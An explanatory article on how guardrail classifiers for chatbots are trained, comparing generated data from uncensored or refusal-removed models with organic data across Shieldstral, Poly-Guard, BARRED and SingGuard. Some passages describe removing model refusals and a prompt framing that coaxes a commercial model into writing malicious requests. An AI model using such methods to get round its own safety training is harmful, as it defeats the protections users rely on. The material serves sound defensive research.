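# Can guardrails trained on data from a model with little safety tuning handle real user harms?

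## What guardrails are and how their training data is made

A guardrail is a classifier, separate from the AI system it protects, that judges whether a prompt to that system or a response from it is harmful under some policy. A company that runs a chatbot can use a guardrail to check each user's message before the chatbot answers, and each answer before the user reads it. If the guardrail flags either one, the product blocks it or sends it to a human reviewer. Developers also train chatbots to decline harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around that training), and retraining a large model whenever a policy changes is slow and expensive. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives both problems as reasons for adding a smaller, separate model.

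*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to social media moderation. Most guardrails today are language models, with a few hundred million to about twenty billion parameters, that their builders have fine-tuned (trained further on selected examples) for this one job. Real harmful text is scarce and sensitive, so much of the training text now comes from other language models.

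### From a piece of text to a verdict

Shieldstral, a guardrail that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, has an unusually simple design. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, give it an input with three fields: an instruction that sets the context and the strictness, a yes/no question (does this content promote violence?), and the document to judge. The model does not write out an answer. The software reads off the probability that the model assigns to "yes" and to "no" as the next word and computes

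score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, with the remainder spread over other words, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. A score above a threshold, 0.5 by default, counts as a violation. Granite Guardian, IBM's family of guardrails, works in nearly the same way, except that Padhi and colleagues first add up the probabilities of each word's spelling variants.

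Operators choose both the threshold and the policy. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. The policy depends on the product, and Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) gives the example of content that is fine in a tool for cybersecurity researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform. It is less clear whether the score can be read as a probability. Mistral calls it calibrated, which would mean that about three in four texts scoring 0.75 are violations. Kang and colleagues, writing a year earlier about other guardrails, found no clear evidence that such word probabilities can be read this way. Some commercial guardrails return only a label, with no score.

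Judging a prompt and judging a response are different tasks, and the right verdicts can differ. If a user asks how to hurt someone without getting caught and the chatbot declines, the prompt is harmful but the response is safe. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, ran into this problem when they built a training dataset at NVIDIA, because their annotators had given each conversation a single verdict. The team kept that verdict for the prompt and, where it was "unsafe", had three language models vote on whether the response was also harmful or merely a refusal. In a conversation, ServiceNow's guardrail, described in *AprielGuard* (2025), checks the assistant's reply for harmful content but checks the user's message only for attempts to manipulate the system.

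### Counting the errors

Research on guardrails repeatedly uses four measures, all calculated from one table of counts. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 1,000 messages, 50 of them harmful, and a guardrail sorts them as follows.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful (40 of 78, or 51%). Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guardrail flags (40 of 50, or 80%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 62.5% here. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the guardrail flags (38 of 950, or 4%).

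Almost half of the flags are wrong, even though the guardrail wrongly flags only one harmless message in 25. This is because only 5% of all traffic in this example is harmful, a share called the prevalence. On a test set that is half harmful, the guardrail would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 87% with the same recall and false positive rate. F1 scores are therefore not comparable between test sets with different shares of harmful messages.

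HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, is an extreme case. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) points out that it has no safe class. A guardrail that flagged every message would therefore get an F1 of 100% on it. The model card of Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* reports a score of 99.4% for HarmBench prompts, which measures recall, not false alarms. On WildGuardTest, which also contains harmless text, the same guardrail has an F1 of 88.1% for prompts and 80.4% for responses.

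### Four sources of training text

Organic data is text that people wrote for their own purposes, such as chat logs or social media posts. It most closely resembles what a guardrail will process in use, and it includes content that a dataset designer might never think of. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor ran in production from April to June 2026 while monitoring the traffic that passed through it for missed threats. The threats selected for retraining included harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese. But only a company with a live product has such traffic, and the logs contain users' private details. In *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research*, an Alan Turing Institute report, Johansson, Bright and colleagues (2024) note that organisations share little online-safety data,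 for reasons that go beyond privacy. Organic data is also inefficient to label. If 5% of messages are harmful, an annotator reads about twenty to find one, and far more for rarer harms.

Red-team data consists of harmful prompts that people wrote to test a system. This avoids the rarity problem and most of the privacy problem, but the data covers only what the writers think to try. People also have to be paid to write and read the material, and the work is distressing. The labelling alone is a large job. Twelve annotators produced 86,736 annotations for the 34,248 samples in *AEGIS2.0*. At least three people judged each item, and they agreed about 74% of the time. IBM paid an outside firm to have three people label each of 7,000 prompt-response pairs.

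A builder can also have a language model write the text from scratch by giving it a category of harm, a rule or a few examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) starts from a written policy and turns each part of it into matched harmful and harmless prompts. This produces 1,259,451 records, of which 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless but borderline, and 17.2% are ordinary harmless text. Hiring annotators to write that much would be too expensive, whereas generated text needs few people to look at it. If a category has too few examples, the builder can generate more.

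Generating data does not guarantee privacy or full coverage. Johansson and colleagues warn that generated data is "not privacy-preserving by default", because a generator can reproduce fragments of the real text it learned from. The data can also miss unusual cases and carry over the generator's biases. Producing more of it does not capture changes in people's behavior since the original data was collected.

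Rewritten data starts from an existing text, and the rewrite either keeps the text's label or changes it. Ilin and colleagues at Apple kept the label when they had models paraphrase prompts by changing the tense or swapping in synonyms. Their full set had a million queries, of which 200,000 were paraphrases and 800,000 were new. Changing the label usually means turning a safe text into an unsafe one, as Mistral did for part of Shieldstral's training data. Rewriting costs about as little as generating text from scratch, and it bases the result on an existing text, often one a person wrote. It also carries over any private details in the source. If the model fails to make a safe text harmful, a harmless example enters the training set marked as harmful. Builders filter for this, but Mistral acknowledges that some noise remains in both its synthetic and its public data.

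In practice, datasets mix these sources. Apple's pipeline began with examples from human red-teamers, including borderline requests to a music service, and then used language models to generate more from them. NVIDIA describes the prompts in *AEGIS2.0* as coming from real-world interactions, but one of its four source collections came from AI-assisted red-teaming.

### Why builders use models that rarely refuse

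An ordinary commercial chatbot asked for ten thousand realistic threats or self-harm requests will mostly refuse. Ghosh and colleagues found that current models with safety training do not easily engage with harmful queries, and instead decline or steer the conversation elsewhere. ServiceNow had to use keyword checks and a second language model to remove refusals and answers that turned out safe from its generated data. If a generator refuses the gravest requests most often, removing its refusals leaves the data short of those examples.

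Diluted answers are harder to screen out than refusals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows three replies to a request for a bomb-making tutorial. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, refuses in one line. A version of the same model with its refusals removed starts on the tutorial. A third version, retrained for safety, treats "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and gives a recipe for chicken fajitas. A keyword filter would catch the refusal but miss the recipe, and a careless dataset builder would label the recipe as weapons content.

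This is why a language model with minimal safety tuning is appealing. Such a model rarely refuses harmful requests, either because nobody trained it to refuse or because someone removed that training. Four kinds of these models are in use.

- A base model has learned only to continue text. It has had no training as an assistant, so it has no particular habit of refusing, though it may also wander off the task.
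- A lightly tuned instruction model follows requests like any chatbot but has had little safety training. Older models from Mistral are the usual choice. In tests reported in *GR-SAP* (2026), a Mistral model gave harmful replies to 31.4% of one set of prompts, against 1.4% or less for three other model families.
- Some models learned to follow instructions from examples that contained few or no refusals. The best known are the Dolphin models, which volunteers build on top of open models such as Mistral's.
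- Other models once had ordinary safety training, and someone later removed their refusals. The altered Llama 3 above is one of these.

People commonly call the last two kinds "uncensored," and papers often give no more detail than that. The difference matters because a base model imitating web text and a chatbot with its refusals removed are likely to write rather different prose from the same instruction.

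Three datasets show how much the arrangements vary. For *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh and colleagues ran existing prompts through Mistral-7B-v0.1, so the language model wrote only the responses. The model's name suggests it is the base release, and they describe it as suitable for commercial use. When they inspected the responses, they found that it had complied with so many harmful requests that the dataset was short of refusals. They therefore generated 5,200 refusals with a different model, Google's Gemma-2-27B. They did not check whether the Mistral responses were coherent, because their aim was a balanced set of safe and unsafe responses.

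By contrast, language models wrote all of the training data for *AprielGuard*. ServiceNow says the unsafe content came from Mixtral-8x7B, another Mistral model, and its own uncensored models. The set has about 328,000 samples, of which roughly 131,000 are unsafe.

Ilin and colleagues used uncensored models to write the unsafe queries and ordinary, censored ones to write the safe queries. The uncensored model they name is a Dolphin version of Mixtral. Using different models for the two classes is convenient, but a classifier can then score well by learning to tell the models apart.

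The practice continued in 2026. *UniGuard*, which appeared that October, reports using an uncensored model "to avoid refusal", especially for records of AI agents at work. Kang and colleagues built the harmful half of their dataset with "less safety-aligned or uncensored LLMs". IBM, by contrast, used the instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral for Granite Guardian's synthetic prompts, and combined them with its human-labelled pairs.

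### The question and three answers to it

A generator that never refuses can give builders enough harmful examples, but those examples may not resemble what people type. Ilin and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic datasets may lack the complexity and noise of real data. This leaves a distribution gap, which is a difference between the text a classifier was trained on and the text it has to classify in use. Machine-written text can also have recognisable patterns. In *Fence* (2026), a prompt that asks a language model to pick the synthetic, harmful sample out of a pair tells it to look for text that is "vague, overly generic, or unnaturally coherent". A guardrail could learn to rely on the same cues during training, and they would not help it detect harmful text written by people.

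Views differ on whether guardrails trained on data from a model with minimal safety tuning can handle harms from real users. Some hold that generated data is enough, provided that builders make it varied, filter it well and cover the whole policy. Sceptics reply that generated examples of harm differ too much from real ones, so a guardrail can do well on machine-written tests and still miss harmful text that people write. Others argue that builders should combine the two, using generated text for coverage and real text to fit the guardrail to actual use.

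## The case that generated data is enough

People who think generated data is enough argue that a guardrail only has to judge whether a text breaks a policy, not write like a user or predict what users will type next. If a policy bans threats, a threat breaks it whether a teenager or a language model wrote it, and a guardrail that has learned what makes a text threatening should catch both. On this view, training text has to show the difference between what the policy allows and what it bans, and it matters much less whether that text resembles real traffic.

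Mistral makes this case most directly, under the motto "Teach discrimination, not memorization". The company argues that a model trained on a fixed set of policy labels learns only to sort text into those labels. Mistral therefore trains on deliberately similar policies, so that the model has to work out which of them a text violates. The company calls this "a skill that transfers to unseen, user-defined policies".

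Chat logs are a poor source of data for learning such distinctions. If 5% of messages are harmful and one harmful message in 1,000 concerns a rare harm, such as poaching, annotators would have to read about 20 million messages to find 1,000 examples. A language model can write those examples on request, along with near-misses, which are harmless texts that closely resemble violations. Logs contain some near-misses, but they almost never contain a harmful message and a harmless one that differ by only a few words. Such pairs show most precisely where the boundary between harmful and harmless lies.

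A new policy has no logs, which is why Mazza and Levi (2026) take the argument furthest in *BARRED*. They work at Plurai, which builds custom guardrails, and set out to train a guardrail "purely" from synthetic data, starting with only a written policy and a few unlabelled examples. One of their test policies forbids a customer-service assistant from disclosing the GPS coordinates of individual employees. They took this rule from a public benchmark that had only 22 test dialogues for it.

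This view also makes the writing style of an uncensored model fairly unimportant, because its prose does not have to pass for a user's.

The argument depends on the quality of the generated examples. They must cover the policy and be labeled correctly. The harmful and harmless examples also must not differ in some incidental way that a classifier could learn instead of the policy. Builders have developed a different technique for each problem.

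### Shieldstral: several training examples from one rewrite

Shieldstral was trained only partly on generated data. Of its 54.1 million training samples, about 4.4 million are rewrites of safe text, 45.2 million are text samples from public datasets, and the rest involve images. But the rewrites are the clearest attempt to apply the argument about policy boundaries, and *Shieldstral* describes them in detail.

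Mistral first merged the categories of 11 existing taxonomies into a single tree. It has 11 broad classes at the top, 73 specific categories (the "leaves") at the bottom, and subcategories in between. For each category in the tree, a language model receives a safe text, the target category and a sibling, which is a closely related category that the rewrite has to avoid. In a single reply, the model writes

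1. an unsafe version of the text that violates the target category but not the sibling,
2. a yes/no question about the target category, and
3. a yes/no question about the sibling.

Software then builds the training samples by pairing the rewritten text with the target question, answered "yes", and with the sibling question, answered "no". A text that violates a leaf category also violates every category above it, so the software adds a "yes" sample for each of those, using a question from a ready-made pool. One call to the language model therefore yields *k* + 2 samples for a category with *k* levels above it.

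This example uses a leaf category with two levels above it. The upper two categories come from Mistral's taxonomy, but the leaves and texts are invented. The safe text is "My neighbour's dog barks all night. How should I bring it up with him?" The target leaf is threats, and its sibling is stalking. The language model returns "My neighbour's dog barks all night. Help me write a note so he knows I'll hurt him if it happens again."

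| Question about the rewritten text | Category | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does this message threaten someone with harm? | Threats (target leaf) | Yes |
| Does this message involve following or spying on someone? | Stalking (sibling leaf) | No |
| Does this message harass someone? | Harassment (one level up) | Yes |
| Does this message contain hate, discrimination or harassment? | Hate, Discrimination & Harassment (top class) | Yes |

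This design addresses the risk that a guardrail learns only a vague sense of what unsafe text sounds like. Because the same words appear with both answers, the guardrail can't choose the right answer from alarming vocabulary or a machine-written style alone, and has to compare the text with the question.

This protection is only partial. In the example, the rewritten text is paired with "yes" three times out of four, so a guardrail that treated machine-written style as a sign of harm would still do better than chance on these samples. Mistral also has a simpler prompt for text that is unsafe in some general way. It requests only one question, with the answer "yes", so there is no "no" sample to balance it.

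Appendix E of the paper prints the prompts and the sampling temperature, 0.7, which controls how much the output varies. It does not name the language model that did the rewriting or explain how Mistral handled refusals, so readers cannot tell whether Shieldstral's generated data came from a model with minimal safety tuning. The prompts describe the task as producing "realistic unsafe content for training safety classifiers", which may have led an ordinary model to comply.

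The prompt requires a strict output format, which would probably have exposed outright refusals but not weak rewrites. Mistral describes using a language model to check the labels of its public data and evaluation set, but describes no such check for the training rewrites.

### Poly-Guard: coverage from written rules

A language model that receives only a broad instruction to write harmful text is likely to return to the most familiar harms. Kang and colleagues avoid this by starting from written policies. Their dataset, Poly-Guard, is a benchmark for testing guardrails, but the same procedure could produce training data. (Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, present the conference version. A separate multilingual dataset, on which Mistral tested Shieldstral, has the same name.)

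A software agent collected more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including social media, finance, law and education. OpenAI's GPT-4o model then extracted the individual prohibitions, split compound rules into single ones, merged duplicates and sorted the results into categories. This produced more than 1,000 rules in over 400 categories.

The team then gave an uncensored or lightly safety-tuned model one rule at a time. With the standard prompt, they asked for ten violations in the style of a particular platform, some blatant and some subtle. They used a second prompt to turn each violation into a safe text with as few changes as possible, keeping the sensitive subject but reversing the purpose. For example, a request for a phishing email to send to a company's staff could become a request for one to use in staff training. Finally, they varied the format by turning some examples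 into questions, instructions or conversations. The full dataset has more than 100,000 items.

In this procedure, the list of rules determines which harms the data covers, so that isn't left to the generator. The minimal edits keep a guardrail from relying on keywords, because "phishing" appears in both the harmful text and its safe counterpart.

Written sources can also supply cases that few chat logs would contain. For the EU's AI Act, Kang and colleagues collected over 20,000 paths through an online questionnaire that helps companies work out their legal obligations. About a fifth of these paths describe a prohibited system, and the team used a language model to turn the answers on those paths into requests for help building one. For European privacy law, the team began with real court cases and generated requests that would break the same rules.

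Tests of 19 existing guardrails suggest that they cover some harms poorly. On the part of the dataset built from Instagram's rules, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. This fits the claim that less familiar harms are scarce in existing training data. But the test text is machine-written, so the low score might partly reflect unrealistic examples or debatable labels.

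Poly-Guard also shows that builders do not always need an uncensored model. For the finance domain, Kang and colleagues used o4-mini, an ordinary commercial model from OpenAI, to write the malicious requests. They had each request rephrased to appear well-intentioned, using a prompt that assured the model it was only rewording the request, not carrying it out. They also collected o4-mini's replies to these requests and kept only those that were not refusals. Requests about insider trading or falsified audits may be easier to get from such a model than threats or encouragement of self-harm.

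### BARRED: checking labels when nobody has labelled anything

The label on a generated example records what the builder requested, which may not be what the generator wrote. Mazza and Levi designed BARRED to address this problem and the tendency of language models to write much the same thing each time.

Mazza and Levi first tackle repetitiveness. GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, reads the policy and an unlabelled example and lists ways that cases could differ, which they call dimensions. For the rule about employees' locations, one dimension is what the coordinates refer to. The model then lists possible values for each dimension and gives each value a probability. Requesting a whole list with probabilities brings out unusual values that repeated requests for a single value would tend to miss. The software picks a dimension, a value and a label at random, and GPT-5-mini writes a difficult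 case to match and gives reasons for the label. In Mazza and Levi's tests, accuracy improved as the number of values increased, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Each case then goes through a debate between three instances of the language model. One, the advocate, always defends the intended label. The other two are judges, one inclined to flag borderline cases and one strict about what to flag. The judges assess the text and the advocate's arguments over at most two rounds. If both settle on the intended label, the case enters the training set. Otherwise the generator receives their objections and rewrites the text, and the debate starts again. The software discards a case that still fails after a set number of attempts.

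In one case from the paper, the generator had to write a dialogue in which the assistant does not disclose any employee's location, although coordinates appear in the text. It instead wrote one in which the assistant lists the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges rejected the "harmless" label in both rounds. Without this check, the violation would have entered the training set with that label. In the revised version, the assistant declines to locate the technicians and gives the coordinates of two service centres, the kind of near-miss Mazza and Levi wanted. In more than 30% of 1,350 debates for another task, the judges also did not accept the intended label from the start.

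Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 training examples for each of four tasks and fine-tuned several small models on them. The table gives the accuracy of the best one, GPT-4.1-nano. The first three columns of figures are for test sets that people curated, and the last is for test sets that a language model generated and a person checked.

| Task | Before training | After training | GPT-5-mini, the generator | After training, generated test |
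|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling repeated messages | 52% | 96% | 94% | 93% |
| Protecting employees' locations | 70% | 87% | 87% | 98% |
| Checking an AI agent's plans | 52% | 93% | 92% | 98% |
| Detecting health advice | 80% | 89% | 73% | 99% |

These results are good evidence that generated data can teach a narrow rule. The small model improved on every task with no human labels in its training data. On health advice, it beat GPT-5-mini by 16 percentage points, although GPT-5-mini had written and judged all of that data. A guardrail can apparently become more accurate than the model that generated its training data, when that model is asked the question directly.

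The improvement depended heavily on the debate, and generated labels were not usable here without a proper check. In a separate comparison, a model trained on debated examples was 85% accurate on human-curated data, compared with 58% for one trained on unchecked examples. Accuracy was lower still, at 53%, when a single model criticised and revised its own examples. Mazza and Levi suggest that a model working alone tends to reinforce its first judgment.

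The generated test sets overstated the guardrail's accuracy on two of the tasks, by 11 points for employees' locations and 10 points for health advice. Those tests were probably just easier, since GPT-4.1-nano's scores before training were also higher on them, by 15 and 11 points. The gaps therefore do not necessarily mean that the guardrail had overfitted to machine-written text.

The human-curated sets are also a limited stand-in for real users. Each contains between 112 and 200 items. For the task about plans, a language model wrote the originals and an annotator introduced faults into copies. None of the four tasks involves abuse, threats or self-harm.

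### SingGuard-NSFA: matched pairs from 74 generators

A guardrail can learn the wrong thing even from correctly labeled examples if different models wrote the harmful and the harmless ones, as in the data of Ilin and colleagues. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the AI security lab of the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a way to reduce this risk.

The team defined 185 variants of risk and gave each definition to 74 open-source language models. Every model wrote pairs of similarly worded texts, one risky and one harmless, so that the guardrail would learn "genuine risk-discriminative features rather than relying on spurious surface cues". Because the same model writes both texts in a pair, its style does not reveal which one is risky. Using many models also makes the guardrail less likely to adapt to any one model's phrasing.

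A separate model then labels each text independently, and the software drops any text on which it and the generator disagree. The software also removes near-duplicates within the risky texts and within the harmless ones, but not across the two groups, because that would delete the closely matched pairs that the team considers most informative. In a second round, the generators write variations on the remaining risky texts, and the software keeps roughly 1,000 samples per variant, balanced across generators. Machine translation extends the data to 133 languages, because attackers can switch languages to get past a guardrail trained mainly on English. Finally, a larger model relabels everything and removes any remaining disagreements.

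The result is 935,405 user queries, about 54% of them harmless, and 274,034 responses. Language models wrote all of the original texts.

This procedure handles refusals differently. If a generator refuses to write a risky text, the labelling model should mark the refusal as harmless, and the procedure will discard it because the labels disagree. Another of the 74 models may supply the missing example. A builder with enough generators might therefore not need to seek out uncensored ones, although examples of a harm that nearly all the generators refuse to write about would still be scarce.

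The label checks are less independent than the number of generators suggests. Both the labelling model and the larger model that makes the final check belong to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, so the final check would miss any error the two models share. The guardrail also detects security threats to AI agents, such as attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions or to make an agent run destructive commands. The team deliberately excluded violence, pornography and drugs. A malicious command may have a fairly recognisable form however a user words the request, whereas a threat or an insult can depend on slang and on what the writer and reader know about each other. Success at detecting attacks on agents would therefore be weaker evidence that the method works for harms that depend on such context.

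### What this view predicts

If a guardrail mainly needs to learn a policy's boundary, then guardrails trained on data from a base model, an uncensored chatbot and an ordinary commercial model should do about equally well on messages from real users, as long as the data sets have equal coverage and label quality. Making the generated text more realistic should also help less than adding missing categories or correcting labels.

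The most important prediction of this view is that replacing a guardrail's organic training data with an equal number of generated examples should reduce recall only slightly, perhaps by no more than the normal variation between two training runs. A builder could test this by training the guardrail both ways and comparing the two versions on organic text from a source that neither had seen, with thresholds set to give the same false positive rate. The version without organic data might even do better on rare harms, since the organic data has few examples of them.

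None of the four projects reports this comparison. Mazza and Levi did not train a version of their guardrail on human-written examples. Mistral trained versions of Shieldstral with and without certain data, but these ablations added generated samples to public data without removing the organic text. Mistral also hedged by blending a version trained only on public data into the released model. A real test also needs organic text in the evaluation, because one would expect a high score on machine-written examples whether or not the guardrail can recognise harm from real users.

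## The case that generated harm differs too much from real harm

A classifier learns whatever separates the two classes in its training data. If a language model wrote the harmful examples, the classifier learns what harm looks like in that model's writing. Sceptics argue that users write differently, in ways that affect how the classifier labels their messages. A guardrail could then apply a policy accurately to machine-written text and still misclassify real messages.

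Few researchers defend this position outright. It appears mostly as a limitation admitted by people who build guardrails from generated data. *Fence*, a paper from a JPMorgan Chase team that trained guardrails for two of the bank's own AI tools, says that generated data "may not fully capture the complexity and diversity of real world user inputs". *UniGuard* warns that synthetic records of AI agents at work "may simplify real agent and multi-agent systems". Ilin and colleagues describe a "sim-to-real gap", a robotics term for the problems that arise when a machine trained in simulation has to work in the real world. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) says that the realism of its data depends heavily on who wrote the policy and on the quality of the generator.

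These admissions are weak evidence, because authors routinely list limitations without measuring them. The worry also predates uncensored language models. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) examined 63 datasets for detecting online abuse. Four were "synthetic", which at the time meant people had written the abuse for the dataset. For one, researchers had children act out a bullying scenario in a classroom. Vidgen and Derczynski call such data "inherently non-authentic", although they think experts working in realistic conditions could imitate real abuse well and cover more types of it. The objection therefore applies to any text written for a dataset, whether by a person or a machine.

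### Three differences between training text and user messages

The first difference, which statisticians call covariate shift, is in the inputs. Users misspell words, use slang, paste in long documents and spread a request over several messages. A generator's instructions can rule all of this out. In one prompt for a music service, Ilin and colleagues asked for a single request no longer than a short sentence. A real user might mention a breakup, ask for sad songs two messages later, and say something alarming only after that.

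A guardrail can perform much worse when the format changes. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small guardrail from Alibaba, has an F1 of 85.2% on the prompts in WildGuardTest. On ATBench, which consists of long records of AI agents' actions, *UniGuard* reports an F1 of 9.8% for the same model. Some of that drop may come from new kinds of harm, since an agent can do damage that a single prompt cannot. The team then trained the model on 1,000 cases, most of them also rewritten as conversations and agent records, and its F1 on ATBench rose to 66.4%. So builders can use generated text to fill in a missing format once they know it is missing, but it is harder to add habits of real users that nobody has noticed.

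The second difference, concept shift, is that the same words can deserve different labels in different products. Apple's human-written examples of self-harm requests include "Give me songs for when everything feels pointless and empty." Another company might label this an ordinary request for sad music. A request for computer code is harmless to most assistants, but the JPMorgan team note that a banking chatbot may have to treat it as an attack. *GRAID* (2025), which describes another method of generating harmful text, points out that guardrails in real products often face attacks that look harmless outside those products.

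In these cases, a generator that has only a general description of harm will produce convincing text with the wrong label for the product, and more realistic prose would not help. People disagree about labels too. Vidgen and Derczynski found that builders often cannot merge existing abuse datasets, because the definitions of abuse and the annotation methods differ between them.

Finally, harm is much rarer in use than in training data, a difference known as label shift. On average, 36.7% of the content in the datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed is abusive, but they estimate that the real figure is probably less than 1%, depending on the community. Half of Apple's million generated queries are unsafe. When harm is rarer, a larger share of a guardrail's flags are wrong. This is the sceptics' weakest point, though, because it applies just as much to training sets that people wrote,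 and an operator can partly compensate by raising the threshold for flagging.

### A limit on what the difference can cost

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a classifier that is trained on one kind of text and used on another. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of one group of people and then used for somebody else. Applied to a guardrail trained on generated data, the limit is

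error on user messages ≤ error on generated text + ½ × divergence + λ

The full theorem has one more term, for the uncertainty in estimating the divergence from a limited sample. It shrinks as the sample grows.

The error on generated text is the share of generated texts that the guardrail misclassifies. A builder measures it on generated examples kept out of training.

Half the divergence is the largest gap, across all pairs of classifiers that the training method could produce, between how often a pair disagrees on generated text and how often it disagrees on user messages. If two candidate guardrails disagree on 1% of generated texts but on 31% of user messages, half the divergence is at least 30 percentage points. The builder can then barely tell from the generated data which candidate is better, although the choice matters a great deal to users.

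The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the two kinds of text that any single classifier could reach. It is large if the two kinds of text are labeled by different rules, because no classifier can then satisfy both. The spam filter can work for a new person only if people broadly agree on what counts as spam.

The proof compares the guardrail with the classifier that achieves λ, here called the joint classifier.

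1. Wherever the guardrail is wrong about a user message, either the joint classifier is wrong too or the two disagree. The guardrail's error on user messages is therefore at most the joint classifier's error plus their rate of disagreement.
2. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree on user messages at most ½ × divergence more often than on generated text.
3. They can disagree about a generated text only if one of them is wrong about it. Their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors.

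The limit on the guardrail's error on user messages is the sum of its error on generated texts, half the divergence, and λ, which is the sum of the joint classifier's two errors. If the three terms are 2%, 30 points and 5%, the limit is 37%.

A generator that never refuses can reduce the divergence by supplying examples of the gravest harms. Without those examples, two guardrails can agree on all the training text and still treat those harms quite differently. The generator may still word its requests differently from users. It can do little about λ, because writing anything it is asked to does not determine what a particular product should forbid. It only prevents builders from mislabeling refusals as harmful text.

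Generating more text mainly reduces the first term. When Ilin and colleagues added 100,000 generated examples to their training data, F1 on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real users' messages to a chatbot, rose from 0.49 to 0.59. With a million examples, it was only 0.55. When they then kept only the generated texts whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were similar to those of real ToxicChat examples, F1 reached 0.77.

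Filtering the training data to make it more realistic led to a large improvement, which is evidence that realism is more than a minor concern. But the filter may also have removed garbled or mislabelled texts, and the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from each effect.

A high limit does not prove that the error is high. The divergence reflects the worst pair of classifiers, and it may come from something the actual guardrail ignores, such as punctuation. Large language models can pick up almost any difference between two sets of text. For them, half the divergence could be close to 100 points, which would make the limit uninformative because the error can never exceed 100%. The limit also combines all kinds of error. If 1% of messages are harmful, a guardrail that flags nothing has an error of 1%, so assessing recall requires applying the formula to harmful messages separately.

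Even so, a company could estimate a simpler version of the divergence from its chat logs, without any labels for harm. Ben-David and colleagues show how to do this by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart. The estimate is 2 × (1 − the sum of the classifier's two error rates). If the classifier mistakes 10% of generated texts for user messages, and 10% of user messages for generated texts, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.2), or 1.6 out of a possible 2. If the classifier can only guess, the estimate is 0.

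A comparison of synthetic and real texts has to use only harmful texts or only harmless ones. The JPMorgan team learned this while building *Fence*. They had a language model pick the synthetic text from a pair containing one real and one synthetic text, and they used software to improve the model's instructions. All their synthetic texts were harmful and all their real ones were harmless, so the instructions soon drifted toward picking the harmful text, and the team had to go back to a fixed version.

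### Learning the author instead of the harm

A guardrail trained on the same data can make the opposite mistake and learn to recognise synthetic text instead of harm. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the task.

Suppose someone building a guardrail has 1,000 harmful texts, all from one language model, and 1,000 harmless messages from chat logs. The language model always punctuates correctly and the users never do. A rule that flags harmful content would fit this data perfectly, but so would a rule that flags correct punctuation.

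| Text | Correct verdict | Rule that looks for harm | Rule that looks for good punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: harmful, from the model | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Training: harmless, from a user | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| In use: harmful, from a user | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| In use: harmless, tidied by a writing tool | Pass | Pass | Flag |

Both rules correctly classify all 2,000 training texts and any test set drawn from the same data, so nothing in training favours the rule about harm. The punctuation rule may be easier to learn, because punctuation is the same in all 1,000 harmful texts while the harms vary. A guardrail that learned the punctuation rule would miss every harmful message from a user who punctuates badly.

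Real cues are seldom this perfect, but imperfect cues can mislead a classifier too. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), classifiers learned to judge whether reviews were positive or negative from data in which certain actors' names appeared with one verdict. When 1% of the training reviews contained such a name, the classifier misjudged every test review in which the name appeared with the opposite verdict. Names in only 0.1% of the training reviews also had a significant effect, as did names that sometimes appeared with the other verdict during training.

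Data written by people can have the same flaw. Vidgen and Derczynski cite a finding that a single account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in one widely used dataset. A classifier could do well on that dataset by learning how one person writes. Taking all the harmful text from one generator creates much the same problem.

The training data for *Fence* has the same structure as the invented example. For a guardrail against prompt injection (text that tries to override a chatbot's instructions), the team used 500 harmless queries from the bank's logs and 500 generated attacks. For a guardrail against off-topic questions, they used 250 of each. But they tested both guardrails only on real queries that people had labelled, so it is possible to check for the shortcut.

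A guardrail that had learned only to spot machine-written text would flag almost none of these real queries. Given the test set sizes, its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes) would be about 0.45 for prompt injection and 0.44 for off-topic questions. The best trained guardrails scored 0.92 and 0.66, so they had clearly learned something about the content, especially for prompt injection.

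In the off-topic test, the guardrail classified 76% of the queries correctly, slightly below the 77% it would have scored by flagging nothing. The team also trained guardrails on text generated in one pass, without the repeated revisions meant to make it look real. These guardrails had a macro F1 of 0.86 for prompt injection but only 0.45 for off-topic questions. This again suggests that realism can matter, although the off-topic test had just 46 violations.

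### Rewriting both classes with the same model

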